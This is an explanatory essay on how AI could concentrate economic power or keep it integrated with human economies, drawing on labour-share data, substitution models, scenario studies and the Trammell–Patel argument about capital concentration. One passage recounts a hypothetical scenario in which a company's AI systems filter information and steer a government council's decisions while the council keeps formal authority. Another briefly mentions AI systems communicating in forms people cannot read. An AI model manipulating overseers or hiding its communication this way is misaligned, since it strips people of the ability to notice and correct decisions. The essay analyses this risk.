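# Who Gains Economic Power from AI: Concentration, Rival Blocs or Integration with Human Economies

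## Economic power, ownership and control: what the three outcomes mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) companies are trying to build systems that can do most or all jobs better and more cheaply than people. If they succeed, machines would do most productive work, and the wages that most households live on could shrink or disappear. There are three broad accounts of who would then decide what the machines make and who receives it. Under *concentration*, a small number of people, firms, states or AI systems hold most economic power. Under *rival blocs*, groups of states share AI chips, models and rules among themselves and restrict outsiders' access to them. Under *integration*, AI production stays tied to human economies because people still work in it, own it, tax it or trade with it under shared laws.

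Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, said in November 2026 that much depends on whether AI companies keep competing, according to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026). If they do, AI could become "a cheap and ubiquitous commodity" whose gains spread widely; otherwise, the gains would go to the owners and investors of a handful of winning companies. Barr did not predict which would happen.

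### Power, income and wealth

Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, adapt the sociologist Max Weber's definition of power, describing it as an actor's ability "to secure outcomes it favours, including over the resistance of others". Economic power is power over production, meaning the ability to decide what an economy produces, who may use the product and who receives the income, even against others' wishes.

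Income is a flow of money and wealth is a stock of assets, and a person can have plenty of either without much economic power. A well-paid surgeon decides little outside the operating theatre. A retired teacher with savings in an index fund owns small stakes in a thousand companies but controls none of them. Conversely, the only supplier of an essential part can dictate terms to far richer customers. Stead and Hobbs describe how governments and industries may come to depend in this way on a few providers of AI models or of compute (the chips and computing time used to train and run models). Those providers could then resist regulation and shape markets to their advantage.

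Political power is the ability to make and enforce rules that bind everyone. Economic and political power can be converted into each other fairly easily. A parliament can tax a company or break it up, and a company can lobby the parliament. Hadshar, in *Extreme power concentration*, an article for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, counts great wealth among the main routes by which a small group could influence or bypass existing institutions. This is a reason to define the two kinds of power separately. Whether voters could restrain the owners of AI is disputed, and a definition that combined economic and political power would assume an answer.

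### Capital, income shares and rent

Capital means everything productive except human work, such as factories, chips, software and robots, together with the claims on those things, such as company shares. An economy's income goes either to people for their work or to owners for their capital:

Y = wL + R

Here Y is national income, w is average pay per hour, L is hours worked, and R is everything owners receive. The labour share is wL/Y, the capital share is R/Y, and the two add up to one.

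Workers' pay can rise while the labour share falls. Suppose an economy earns 100 and pays workers 60, then later earns 200 and pays them 80. Workers are a third better off, but their share has dropped from 60 to 40 per cent. The UN's International Labour Organization found a milder change in the world economy, where workers' income rose by 53 per cent over a period in which productivity rose by about 58 per cent, as UN News reported in *Tech progress, automation, AI, cut workers' share of wealth* (2024). Workers' share therefore shrank by roughly 3 per cent of its earlier size. How much further AI could lower it depends largely on how easily capital can replace labour, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution.

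Some of what owners receive is rent, meaning income above what was needed to bring a resource or product into use. Suppose a company would have built a data centre for a return of $100 million a year, but collects $250 million because its rivals cannot get the chips. The extra $150 million is rent. National accounts mostly count it with other income from capital, so two economies can have the same capital share even if owners in one earn an ordinary return that anybody with savings could also earn, while a few firms in the other collect rents that no newcomer can compete away.

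### Ownership, control and three meanings of "AI-controlled"

Ownership is the legal claim to an asset and its income, while control is the practical ability to direct it. The two have long been separate in large companies, where shareholders own the firm and managers run it. AI complicates the separation further because "AI-controlled production" can mean at least three things.

It can mean that people direct AI systems that do the work. For example, a manager decides to make bicycles, which robots and software then design, build and sell. The manager keeps control but needs far fewer employees.

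It can also mean that AI systems make the decisions for human owners. The software chooses whether to produce bicycles or wheelchairs, sets the prices and plans the next factory. The owners collect the profits and keep the right to replace the software.

AI systems could also hold assets themselves, keep the income and reinvest it as they choose. They would need legal rights, or an arrangement with the same effect, and they would have no human owner.

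In practice, it is hard to tell whether someone directs an AI system or merely owns it. Hadshar illustrates this with an invented scenario in which the US government puts all American AI development under a council of officials and company executives. The council runs on systems built by one company, Apex. By 2035 those systems draft most of the proposals, evaluate the options and filter the information that reaches the other members. The council still makes every decision, but Apex's executives get what they want because their systems have been nudging each decision their way. The council's formal authority is therefore a poor guide to who has control. A better test is whether somebody can notice a bad decision, reverse it and replace the system behind it without consequences they would be unwilling to accept. If nobody can, people have lost control even if they still own the system.

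Hadshar limits the article to power held by humans, but acknowledges in a note that this can't be cleanly separated from power held by AI systems, and that many scenarios would involve some of both.

### Three questions for telling the outcomes apart

The three questions are who owns the productive capital, who decides how it is used, and whose cooperation the owners and decision-makers need. The last is the easiest to overlook.

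Large undertakings have always needed many people. Hadshar notes that the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 people at its peak, and that Amazon needs 1.5 million. Someone has to persuade these people that the work is at least acceptable, and they can refuse. Stead and Hobbs list what has given ordinary people bargaining power: their labour, their influence in markets, their role in armies, and the need for their cooperation in government. They add that heads of state have depended on generals and senior officials, and company leaders on boards and executives, any of whom could turn against them. AI could weaken each of these dependencies without changing who holds shares or votes, so looking only at ownership would miss this loss of bargaining power.

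Economic power depends on whose *voluntary* cooperation production needs, and whether those people can realistically refuse it. Being needed is not enough. Plantation owners depended on enslaved workers, who still had almost no economic power because violence and the law stopped them from withholding their work.

| Outcome | Who owns the productive capital? | Who decides its use? | Whose voluntary cooperation is necessary? |
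|---|---|---|---|
| Concentration | Usually a few; sometimes many people whose claims carry no influence | A few people, firms, states or AI systems | Hardly anyone's outside that group |
| Rival blocs | Owners inside each bloc, whether few or many | Firms and governments inside each bloc, within its rules on access | That of suppliers and allies in the same bloc |
| Integration | Many people, directly or through funds and states | Owners, voters, or managers whom they can replace | That of many people, as workers, owners, taxpayers, voters or trading partners |

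"A few" is vague, with no obvious threshold. Other writers reserve their terms for more severe cases. Stead and Hobbs call concentration *extreme* only when a small group uses AI to severely disempower a majority of people and nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse the result. Hadshar has in mind a handful of people making all the important decisions about the future. Concentration as used in the table is a weaker condition, because it could be mild and a later government might undo it.

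The outcomes can also occur together, because they concern different levels, namely persons, firms, states and AI systems. Power may be spread out at one level and narrowly held at another, which a single scale can hide. For example, the scenarios in Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* depend partly on whether one dominant actor or several competing ones develop advanced AI. That is a sensible way to sort paths of AI development, but two competing companies would count as decentralised even if a dozen executives ran both and no one else worked for either.

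### Three test cases

A pension fund might own a company whose managers are all AI systems. The fund's members own the company through trustees, who hold the shares for them, while the AI managers set prices, choose suppliers and plan investment. Listed companies have separated ownership from management in this way for decades. The arrangement counts as integration provided the trustees can dismiss the managers and find others, but that condition could fail without anybody noticing. If one developer supplies the managers for most large companies, trustees who dismiss one set will hire the next from the same developer, which then controls the companies even though millions of pensioners own them. This form of integration may also be temporary, because people acquire pension rights mainly by working. If a fund's members had all stopped earning wages, it would go on paying them, but few new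 people could join, and the arrangement would last about as long as the members did.

If a state owns all AI and pays every citizen the same sum, economic power is still unequal, because the government decides what the machines produce and no longer needs its citizens as workers or taxpayers. Hadshar argues that governments today have a selfish reason to look after their people, because happier and healthier people work more productively and pay more tax, and that automation could remove that reason. Citizens would then have to rely on the vote. If they can remove the government, and the next one really does take control of the AI, the outcome is integration through politics. Otherwise it is concentration, even if the payments are generous. The payment could be the same in both cases, so its size doesn't show who holds power. Hadshar accepts that people without political power might still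 live very comfortably if the powerful chose to allow it.

Two rival blocs, each dominated by one firm, fit the definitions of both concentration and rival blocs. Neither bloc can dictate to the other, and a country outside both may be able to get better terms by bargaining with each. Residents of a bloc, however, face a single firm and cannot turn to its competitor. The same investment funds might hold shares in both firms, but there would still be two blocs, because a bloc is defined by its restrictions on outsiders' access to chips, models and rules, and shared ownership does not lift them. If each firm's shares were spread widely among its bloc's residents, and they could vote out its directors, each bloc would be fairly well integrated internally.

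### The starting point in 2026

No company comes close to dominating world output. Amazon became the largest by revenue, with more than $700 billion in 2025, according to Fortune (2026). The IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) puts world output that year at $118.2 trillion, so Amazon's revenue was about 0.6 per cent of it. A firm with a quarter of world output would be about forty times as large as Amazon. Even the 0.6 per cent figure overstates Amazon's share, because revenue includes the cost of goods bought from other firms, while gross domestic product (GDP) counts only the value that each firm adds.

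However, output is a poor guide to who controls particular inputs. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia took 83 per cent of the market for AI chips by value in early 2026, that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced semiconductors, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI compute.

Hadshar's statement that no country earns more than a quarter of world GDP is now very slightly out of date. In the International Monetary Fund's October 2026 forecasts, as set out in Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026), the United States has a GDP of $32.64 trillion, about 25.5 per cent of a world total just above $128 trillion. China has $21.55 trillion, about 17 per cent. Those figures use market exchange rates. Adjusted for differences in prices between countries, China's share of world output in 2025 was 19.6 per cent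 and the United States' was 14.6 per cent (IMF, 2026). Market rates are the better guide to what a country can buy abroad, including advanced chips, while the adjusted figures are the better guide to how much it produces at home.

The familiar rule of thumb that labour's share of income is near 60 per cent needs a larger correction. In the United States the share did hold between 60 and 65 per cent from the Second World War until early this century, as Reuters notes, but it has since fallen to 52.8 per cent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. That figure covers businesses outside farming, in a series that began in 1947, according to Nordqvist (2026), *U.S. businesses produced more per hour*. Employees' pay and benefits were only 49.6 per cent of gross domestic income in the third quarter, and Main Street Independent's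 *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) adds that 2026 may become the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half. The two figures are compatible because the lower one covers the whole economy and leaves out what self-employed people earn from their work, which the ILO's international measure includes, as Our World in Data's *Labor share of gross domestic product (GDP)* (2026) explains.

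Most of this decline came before today's AI systems existed, so AI is not the main cause. According to Phillips (2026), in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, the American share peaked at 66.2 per cent in 1960 and has mostly been between 54 and 57 per cent since 2010. Barr, too, saw "relatively little displacement" of workers so far. Worldwide, Hadshar puts spending on human labour at around half of GDP, or roughly $50 trillion a year, which is the income at stake if AI systems can do the same work for less.

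## Whether human work stays necessary

People's work gives them bargaining power only while production requires it. If machines can run a factory alone, its staff lose their wages and can no longer threaten to strike, and economic power becomes much easier to concentrate. Integration through shares, taxes or votes would then have to survive without that bargaining power. Rival blocs could form whether or not human work stays necessary, but if it doesn't, their residents could demand much less from the firms and governments that ran them.

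Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, suggests testing whether people are still needed by imagining that half of them stopped working. The economy would collapse if this happened today, but hardly anyone would notice in the economy Restrepo describes, even though many people might still have jobs and some might earn good money. Earning a wage is therefore weaker evidence of bargaining power than it seems.

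David Ricardo dismissed the danger of machinery to workers before Parliament in 1819, but by 1821 he had concluded that it often harmed them, as Krugman recounts in *Technology, Capital and Skills* (2026). Technology that raises demand for capital and lowers demand for labour can push wages down even while national income grows. Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in June 2026 that machines did take the jobs of Ricardo's day, yet the share of prime-age Americans in work is now higher than at any time except around 2000. Goods became cheaper, and people spent the savings on services that needed workers.

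In the same conversation, Phil Trammell, head of economics at the research organisation Epoch, pointed out a weakness in that precedent. No product has ever had a supply chain that runs entirely without people. Across the whole supply chain for American computers and electronics, only about half the cost goes to capital, and people earn the rest.

### How the capital share moves as machines accumulate

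The elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures how strongly firms switch between machines and people when their relative cost changes. In an example from Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, wages rise 10 per cent relative to the cost of equipment, and firms respond by using 20 per cent more equipment per worker. The elasticity is then about 2. The usual production function with a constant elasticity is

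Y = [aK^p + (1 − a)L^p]^(1/p), where p = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is output, K is capital, L is labour and a is a number between 0 and 1 that sets capital's weight in production. If firms compete, a unit of capital earns what one more unit would add to output, which is r = aK^(p − 1)Y^(1 − p). Multiplying by K and dividing by Y gives the capital share, a(K/Y)^p. The same steps give a labour share of (1 − a)(L/Y)^p, and dividing one by the other removes Y:

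capital share ÷ labour share = [a/(1 − a)] × (K/L)^p

The sign of p determines whether more capital per worker raises or lowers the capital share. When σ is below 1, p is negative and the share falls. Economists call capital and labour gross complements in that case. When σ is above 1, p is positive, the share rises, and the two are gross substitutes.

Suppose capital starts with 40 per cent of income, so the ratio of capital's share to labour's is 40/60, or 0.667, and capital per worker then rises tenfold. If the elasticity is 0.5, p is −1, the ratio falls to 0.067 and capital's share drops to about 6 per cent. If the elasticity is 2, p is 0.5, the ratio rises by a factor of the square root of ten, to 2.11, and capital's share rises to about 68 per cent.

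| Elasticity of substitution | Capital share after a tenfold rise in capital per worker | Output per worker, as a multiple of its old level | Wage, as a multiple of its old level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6% | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 40% | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 68% | 3.5 | 1.9 |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 87% | 4.6 | 1.0 |

If owners had ten times as many machines, their income would fall to about a quarter of its former level at an elasticity of 0.5, because the machines would be useless without people to work alongside them. At an elasticity of 2, wages would nearly double, but workers would receive less than a third of total income.

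According to Albrecht, most estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor are well below 1, which is why past accumulation of machinery did not give owners an ever larger share of income. But those estimates are for machines that needed people to run them. A robot that can do a worker's whole job is a much closer substitute, and Albrecht finds it plausible that AI will make substitution easy.

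Even so, the capital share need not approach 100 per cent. Savers stop adding machines once the return no longer covers wear, obsolescence and the reward they want for waiting. Suppose machines initially return 11.5 per cent a year before wear, the elasticity is 2, machines lose 5 per cent of their value annually and savers want 4 per cent on top. Capital per worker then grows to about two and a half times its initial level, and the capital share levels off at 51 per cent. If faster progress makes machines obsolete sooner and they lose 7 per cent a year, the share levels off at 42 per cent. This limit is real, but the calculation leaves out further progress. If AI kept making machines cheaper to build, returns would stay up and capital could keep growing.

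Albrecht also treats perfect substitution as the case where labour becomes worthless, which doesn't follow from the formula. Adding machines doesn't change the wage, and workers' share shrinks only because owners' income grows. The wage itself falls only if a machine that does the same work becomes cheaper.

### Bottlenecks

Jobs consist of many tasks, and AI may fully replace people in some while leaving them essential in others. Suppose a service takes ten hours, one for each of ten tasks, and AI takes over nine of the tasks. A worker can now deliver ten times as much. Employment rises if the lower price leads customers to buy more than ten times as much, and falls if they buy less than that. Patel contrasted food, which people stop buying once they have eaten enough, with software, for which demand seems to keep growing as the price drops.

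The tenth task, which only people can do, would limit total output. With an elasticity of 0.5 and the starting shares above, no quantity of machines could raise output by more than 67 per cent. The people who do that task could therefore bargain very hard.

Workers keep this position only while there is some necessary task that machines cannot do, and Restrepo asks what happens when there is none. Restrepo assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as knowing how to do all economically valuable work with compute, including physical work through computer-controlled machines. Bottleneck work is work that has to expand, or else become ever more expensive, for the economy to keep growing. Likely examples are energy, food, logistics and science. The economy can grow without more of what Restrepo calls supplementary work, such as hospitality, crafts and perhaps academic economics.

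Compute can keep growing and the number of people cannot grow nearly as fast. If people alone did some piece of bottleneck work, it would fall further and further behind the rest of the economy, and its price would rise until it paid to spend compute on it. So machines eventually do all bottleneck work, though people may go on doing some of it alongside them. If all work is of this kind, output becomes

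Y = A(Q + H)

where Q is the economy's compute, H is the compute it would take to replace everyone's work, and A is the output from one unit of compute. Before full automation, more machines made workers more valuable. Here the two simply add up. The labour share is H/(Q + H), which goes to zero as Q grows. Allowing for supplementary work that people keep to themselves changes little, because its pay stays below the cost of the compute that could replace it.

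How soon this would matter is very uncertain. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations a second, and that all computers together could manage about 10²¹. On those figures, eight billion people have between 80,000 and 8 million times the capacity of the machines. If compute doubled every year, machines would match people in 16 to 23 years, and the labour share could still be about half at that point. But a brain's capacity is a poor measure of the compute needed to do a person's work. A pocket calculator does a clerk's sums with a tiny fraction of that capacity, and efficient ways of doing other human work would bring the date forward a lot.

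Wages also depend on what limits automation along the way. If compute is the limit, machines take over tasks gradually and wages change smoothly. If know-how is the limit, people whose skills nobody can yet automate may earn a large premium, but they lose it abruptly when somebody automates the last task they can do.

Bottlenecks can also give firms a reason to replace people. Patel suggested, and Trammell agreed, that once AI systems work thousands of times faster and communicate in forms people can't read, a human in the process becomes the unreliable part. A firm might remove the person from the last tenth of a job because doing that part slowly or carelessly lowers the value of the rest.

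### What comparative advantage guarantees

Some economists expect people to find work even if machines do everything better. Under Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage, two parties can gain from trade even if one is worse at everything, because the gains depend on how much of one thing each must give up to make another.

Suppose an hour on a server produces 100 contract reviews or 20 maths lessons, and a person can produce one of either in an hour. Each lesson produced on the server means five fewer reviews, while each lesson the person produces means only one fewer. The server's owner and the person both gain if the owner trades more than one but fewer than five reviews for each of the person's lessons.

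The trouble is the price. The person's lesson saves a twentieth of a server-hour, so nobody will pay more for it than a twentieth of what the server costs to run. If a server-hour costs $40, the person can earn up to $2 an hour. If the cost falls to $2, the limit is 10 cents, or 80 cents for an eight-hour day. The person's comparative advantage is exactly what it was, at five reviews to one. It settles which job the person should do, while the cost of compute settles the pay:

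highest possible wage = compute needed to replace an hour's work × price of that compute

This cap is the central result in Restrepo. It provides some guarantee of trade, because compute used on lessons can't be used for anything else. Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, link it to the common comparison of people with ants, with which a far more capable species might still find something worth trading. But the guarantee is weak, since the trade in the example doesn't happen if finding, instructing and checking the human teacher costs 15 cents an hour.

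There may also be no line of work that only people do. In Ricardo's model of trade between two countries, a large country with enough resources can end up producing both goods and setting their relative price. Restrepo points out that the AI economy would be the large country and people the small one.

A low money wage need not mean poverty, since machines that make lessons cheap would also make many other goods cheap. Restrepo proves that total wages would buy at least as much as before AGI. A representative group of workers could always withdraw, ignore AI and produce what they did before, so a competitive market has to pay them at least that much. The proof covers workers as a whole, so some could lose while others gained. It also assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs, but workers who withdrew would need farmland and energy, and would have to outbid data centres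 for them. If the land that grows a day's food could earn $3 as a site for servers, a person earning 80 cents a day could not afford the food, even if the servers' owner were willing to trade with them.

Restrepo accepts that the argument fails if other inputs are scarce. The total of wages and land rents would still rise, and AI could help expand the supply of energy and usable land. That is reassuring for landowners, but people with only their labour to sell have no guarantee of a living wage.

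### Work that customers want a person to do

The wage cap depends on customers accepting AI in place of a human. Restrepo assumes they will if the AI is good enough, and imagines an AI therapist with the skill of a whole team of experts, available at any hour. Imas disagrees, arguing that horses lost their work because people cared only about the cart arriving. If customers specifically want a human, no amount of compute can substitute for one, and the cap doesn't apply.

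Imas uses the term "relational sector" for goods and services that people value more because a human took part. It could include far more than ballet and live music. A doctor might leave every task to AI except giving the diagnosis and comforting the patient, and would still have a job if patients paid extra for a human to do those two things.

The best-known example is Starbucks, which Imas discusses in *What will be scarce?* (April 2026). Coffee is easy to make by machine, and Starbucks spent several years automating more of the work. According to Imas, the company then decided this was a mistake, rolled automation back and began hiring more baristas per store. The case is suggestive at most, because Starbucks also brought back ceramic cups and comfortable seats, and nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the staff.

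In a cleaner experiment, which Imas described to Patel, participants bid real money for an art print that some believed a person had made and others believed AI had made. When only one copy existed, they valued the human print much more. When they learned that there were 500 copies, the price of the human print fell a lot, while the price of the AI print didn't change. People seem to pay for a connection with a particular artist. This is good evidence that a preference for human work exists, but that preference may not support mass employment, because the service a barista gives to hundreds of strangers a day is more like one of the 500 copies than the single print.

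If machines make everything except human services, the labour share of income equals the fraction of all spending, including investment, that goes on those services. If the economy invests 40 per cent of its income in machines that other machines build, and consumers spend half of the remaining 60 per cent on human services, the labour share is 30 per cent. If the economy invests 90 per cent and consumers still spend half of the rest on human services, the labour share is 5 per cent. Trammell thinks the high-investment economy is more likely in the long run, partly because people who never tire of accumulating capital will save the most and come to own most of it.

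Trammell's other reason is that machines will make new things to buy. A Mongolian of the distant past might have predicted that a rich society would soon have enough yurts, yogurt and horses and would spend the rest of its income on singers. Instead, people invented thousands of other things, and singers still receive a negligible share of spending. Trammell grants that if people tired of machine-made goods quickly enough, spending would shift towards human services, and the labour share could even rise.

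Billionaires' spending today doesn't settle whether human work will stay necessary. In an exchange that Imas published, Trammell objected that you couldn't have predicted the budget of an American on $40,000 in 2026 by studying someone with 40 times the average income in medieval England. Imas agreed that AI will do more than make existing goods cheaper. Both sides lack the data they need, mainly on how much extra people would pay to keep a human in each kind of service, and Imas has called for a "Manhattan Project" to collect it.

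On present evidence, human services seem more likely to preserve some jobs than workers' power. A strike by carers or musicians would upset their customers, but power stations, farms and data centres would keep running.

### Three scenarios for 2030

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) presents three scenarios for the United States in the nearer future, without assigning them probabilities. It uses a model to calculate wages, unemployment and the labour share from assumptions about AI. The Anthropic Institute, the research institute of the AI company Anthropic, published the paper in September.

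Each scenario sets how much of the economy's work AI can do, how much of that work firms give it, and how much cheaper it makes each task. It also sets how often AI replaces workers instead of helping them, and how many new tasks appear for people. Firms assign each piece of work to a person or a machine, whichever costs less. People and machines are perfect substitutes within a task, and the elasticity of substitution across tasks is 0.5.

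An elasticity of 0.5 made the capital share collapse in the earlier example, yet here the capital share rises. This is because automation, unlike adding machines, transfers whole tasks from labour to capital, along with the pay attached to them.

In the extreme scenario, AI can affect half of all tasks that people do by 2030, firms use it for 60 per cent of that work, and it replaces the worker in 90 per cent of those cases. Machines therefore take over 27 per cent of labour's tasks, which used to cost 16.2 per cent of national income. AI more than doubles productivity on these tasks, and demand for them doesn't grow in proportion as their price falls, so spending on them drops to about 10.9 per cent of national income. This raises capital's share from 40 to 50.9 per cent. Demand for data centres and other equipment also raises the return on capital, which brings capital's share to about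 55 per cent and leaves labour with 45.

The model calculates wages and unemployment by dividing workers into two groups: those in cognitive occupations, which cover management, professional, sales and office jobs, and those in all other occupations. AI takes work only from the cognitive group. Each year, pay in that group closes only half the gap to the market-clearing level, which is too slow to keep everyone employed, so firms lay people off. Those people then look for work in other occupations, such as construction or care, where their skills are of little use and employers need time to create openings. Wages in these other occupations rise because AI makes the economy richer and cannot do their work.

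| Outcome at the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Average wage compared with no AI | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Wage in cognitive occupations | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
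| Wage in all other occupations | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

In the extreme scenario, workers' total income is only 0.5 per cent higher than without AI, while capital income is 81 per cent higher, so nearly all the gain goes to owners of capital. The average wage still rises because fewer workers share almost the same total.

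These results depend on how quickly investors can add capital. If the supply of capital is much less responsive than Korinek and colleagues assume, the average wage in the extreme scenario ends 9 per cent below its path without AI and the labour share falls to 41 per cent. If investors will supply any amount at the old rate of return, the average wage ends 30 per cent above that path, although the labour share still falls to 49 per cent. The split between lower pay and lost jobs is also uncertain. If pay is fully flexible, cognitive workers' wages fall by 42 per cent and their unemployment rate stays at 2.6 per cent. If pay is very rigid, those still employed end up earning slightly more than they would without AI, but the group's unemployment rate reaches 24 per cent.

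The model's biggest omission is robotics. Wages outside the office rise by a third in the extreme scenario because machines in the model don't improve at physical work, which remains a strong bottleneck. Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030 largely because of this omission. If robots removed the bottleneck, the electricians and carers who gain most in the model would face the same competition as office workers.

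### Jobs and pay so far

Cognitive occupations employ 62.4 per cent of American workers, so AI could eventually reach well over half of jobs without robots. Actual use is much lower. A measure based on work-related use of Anthropic's assistant Claude put average exposure at 14 per cent of working time in late 2025, with 22 per cent in cognitive occupations and 1 per cent in other occupations. This measure is conservative because it counts assistance at half weight and ignores tasks for which few people use Claude. A Census Bureau survey from the same period found that 18 per cent of firms used AI, or 32 per cent when weighted by employment.

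Job losses from AI were still hard to find in mid-2026. Imas told Patel that the Yale Budget Lab's data showed barely any effect, even among software engineers, where hiring of junior developers was slightly below trend and demand for senior ones had, if anything, increased. This is only weak evidence against the extreme scenario, because the three scenarios hardly differ before 2028.

The labour share is harder to interpret. The official American figure is 52.8 per cent, below the 60 per cent at which Korinek and colleagues start. With the same changes in automation and returns, an economy that started at 52.8 per cent would end near 39 per cent in the extreme scenario. But Imas cites work by the economist Atkinson which finds that the share hasn't fallen under constant accounting rules.

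Korinek told Axios that the next year or two will show how fast AI's abilities, firms' use of it and the resulting productivity gains are growing (*New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*).

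## How ownership of capital could concentrate

If machines come to do most of the work, a household's income will depend more on what it owns than on what its members can do. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) models an economy in which a family that loses wages can still end up better off if it holds claims on the machines and the rents they earn, while a family without such claims just loses the wages.

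The best-known argument that a few people will end up with nearly all of these claims comes from Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (December 2025). They start from the French economist Thomas Piketty, who argued in 2013 that wealth keeps concentrating down the generations until a large war or a spendthrift heir interrupts the process. In their view Piketty was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future. Their argument runs as follows:

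1. AI and robots become able to replace human labour throughout the economy.
2. Almost all income then goes to the owners of capital.
3. The rich save a larger part of their income than other people, and earn higher returns on what they save.
4. As capital accumulates, its return no longer falls enough to correct the gap.
5. Therefore, unless governments redistribute on a large scale, income and ownership become more and more concentrated.

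In *Dos Capital*, a mostly hostile reply to Trammell and Patel, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that their conclusion follows from their premises, including several they leave unstated, but questions whether to grant those premises.

### Why Piketty was probably wrong about the past

Trammell and Patel imagine a desert in which a few people own all the oases. Water is scarce, so they can charge a lot for it. An owner who digs one more oasis gets richer. But if every owner keeps digging until the desert is a swamp, the price of water falls so far that the owners earn less than they did at the start, even though they sell more, and everyone who uses water gains at their expense.

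Capital has mostly complemented labour. Extra hammers are worth little without extra hands, so each investor who adds machines lowers the return on everybody else's and raises wages. Piketty's argument requires the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour to have been above 1 for centuries, and Trammell and Patel give several reasons to doubt this. In rich countries the capital share has generally stayed between 20 and 40 per cent. That is unsurprising if production needs both capital and labour, just as spending on left shoes keeps pace with spending on right shoes, but it would be an odd coincidence if machines could simply replace people. Among countries with equally advanced technology, those with more capital per worker tend to have smaller capital shares. A review by Knoblach and colleagues of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies also found robust evidence that capital does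 not easily replace labour in the United States.

Inventors' choices also suggest that labour is the scarce input. If a firm had a hundred workers and a thousand robots that did the same job, making the robots 1 per cent better would be worth ten times as much as making the workers 1 per cent better. Yet most innovation saves labour. If capital could expand output on its own, each improvement in technology would also speed up growth permanently, but the leading economies have grown at a roughly steady rate.

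The stability of the capital share is weaker evidence than it used to be, because a labour share of 52.8 per cent in American business leaves 47 per cent for capital, which is outside the historical range. The direct estimates of substitution are harder to dismiss.

Piketty found that Britain and France had unusually little capital relative to output in the middle of the 20th century, and that capital's share of income also fell. If capital and labour were complements, the share should have risen. Trammell and Patel answer that governments regulated capital heavily in those years, and that rebuilding after the wars may have been unusually productive because the workers and know-how were already there. They also cite the economist Matthew Rognlie, who excluded housing, corrected for depreciation and prices, and found that the capital stock and the capital share did move in opposite directions.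 Brad DeLong was not persuaded that concentration corrects itself, and answered Rognlie with a "perhaps" in Project Syndicate in 2015.

If Trammell and Patel are right about the past, AI would change more than it would if Piketty is right, because it would remove a correction that has worked until now. A shortage of workers would no longer limit capital if robots could build and operate other robots.

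### How large the owners' share has to become

Concentrated ownership of something produces much income inequality only if that thing earns a large share of the economy's income. Two private firms grow 60 to 80 per cent of America's carrots, but this makes hardly anyone poorer. The argument therefore depends heavily on its second premise, which Albrecht attacks.

Albrecht thinks the capital share could level off at 60 or 70 per cent because of the earlier limit on accumulation. Fast progress tightens that limit. Trammell and Patel themselves cite a 30 per cent annual loss of value for graphics chips. If AI hardware loses value at that rate and savers want a 3 per cent return, the hardware has to keep earning more than 33 per cent a year, however many machines there already are.

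This is a good objection to the claim that owners will receive everything. It does much less to the claim that incomes will become extremely unequal. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has it all. Suppose capital receives 70 per cent of income, the coefficient is 0.75 for income from capital and 0.35 for wages, and people rank in the same order for both. The coefficient for all income is then

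0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.35 = 0.63

Even Albrecht's intermediate case would be about as unequal as the most unequal country on record, which Trammell and Patel give as South Africa in 2014.

Trammell makes a similar point in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). A labour share that settled below 5 per cent would have nearly the same implications as a share of zero, and so would a larger share that went mainly to a few star performers. The essay also supports Trammell's prediction that new machine-made products will draw spending away from human services. It gives the example of the original Coca-Cola, whose share of American soda sales fell from over half in 1940 to under a fifth today because other firms kept inventing drinks that some people liked better. Even a free concert could lose its audience if people preferred to spend the evening on a machine-made alternative.

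Trammell admits that these analogies could fail. People still pay more to watch humans play chess than to watch computers, even though computers play far better.

### Who owns capital now

A Gini coefficient is the average gap between two people picked at random, divided by twice the average amount per person. Trammell and Patel put the American coefficient for income before redistribution at 0.42, which makes the average gap 84 per cent of average income. For wealth they put it at 0.75, which makes the average gap one and a half times average wealth. About a quarter of Americans own nothing or owe more than they own.

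Shares are even more concentrated. The richest 1 per cent of households own 54 per cent of publicly traded shares held by American households, the next 9 per cent own 39 per cent, the next 40 per cent own 6 per cent, and the poorest half own 1 per cent. In 2022, 42 per cent of households owned no shares. If holdings were equal within each of these four groups, the Gini coefficient would be 0.90. This is a minimum, because evening out holdings within a group can only lower the coefficient, although Trammell and Patel hesitate to describe it that way. The true figure must be higher, because holdings within the top 1 per cent are very unequal.

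If everyone's wealth were in a single fund that owned all the world's capital, full automation would raise the Gini coefficient for income to about 0.75, the current figure for wealth. But people own different kinds of capital. Among the poorest half of Americans, about half of wealth is real estate, usually the family home.

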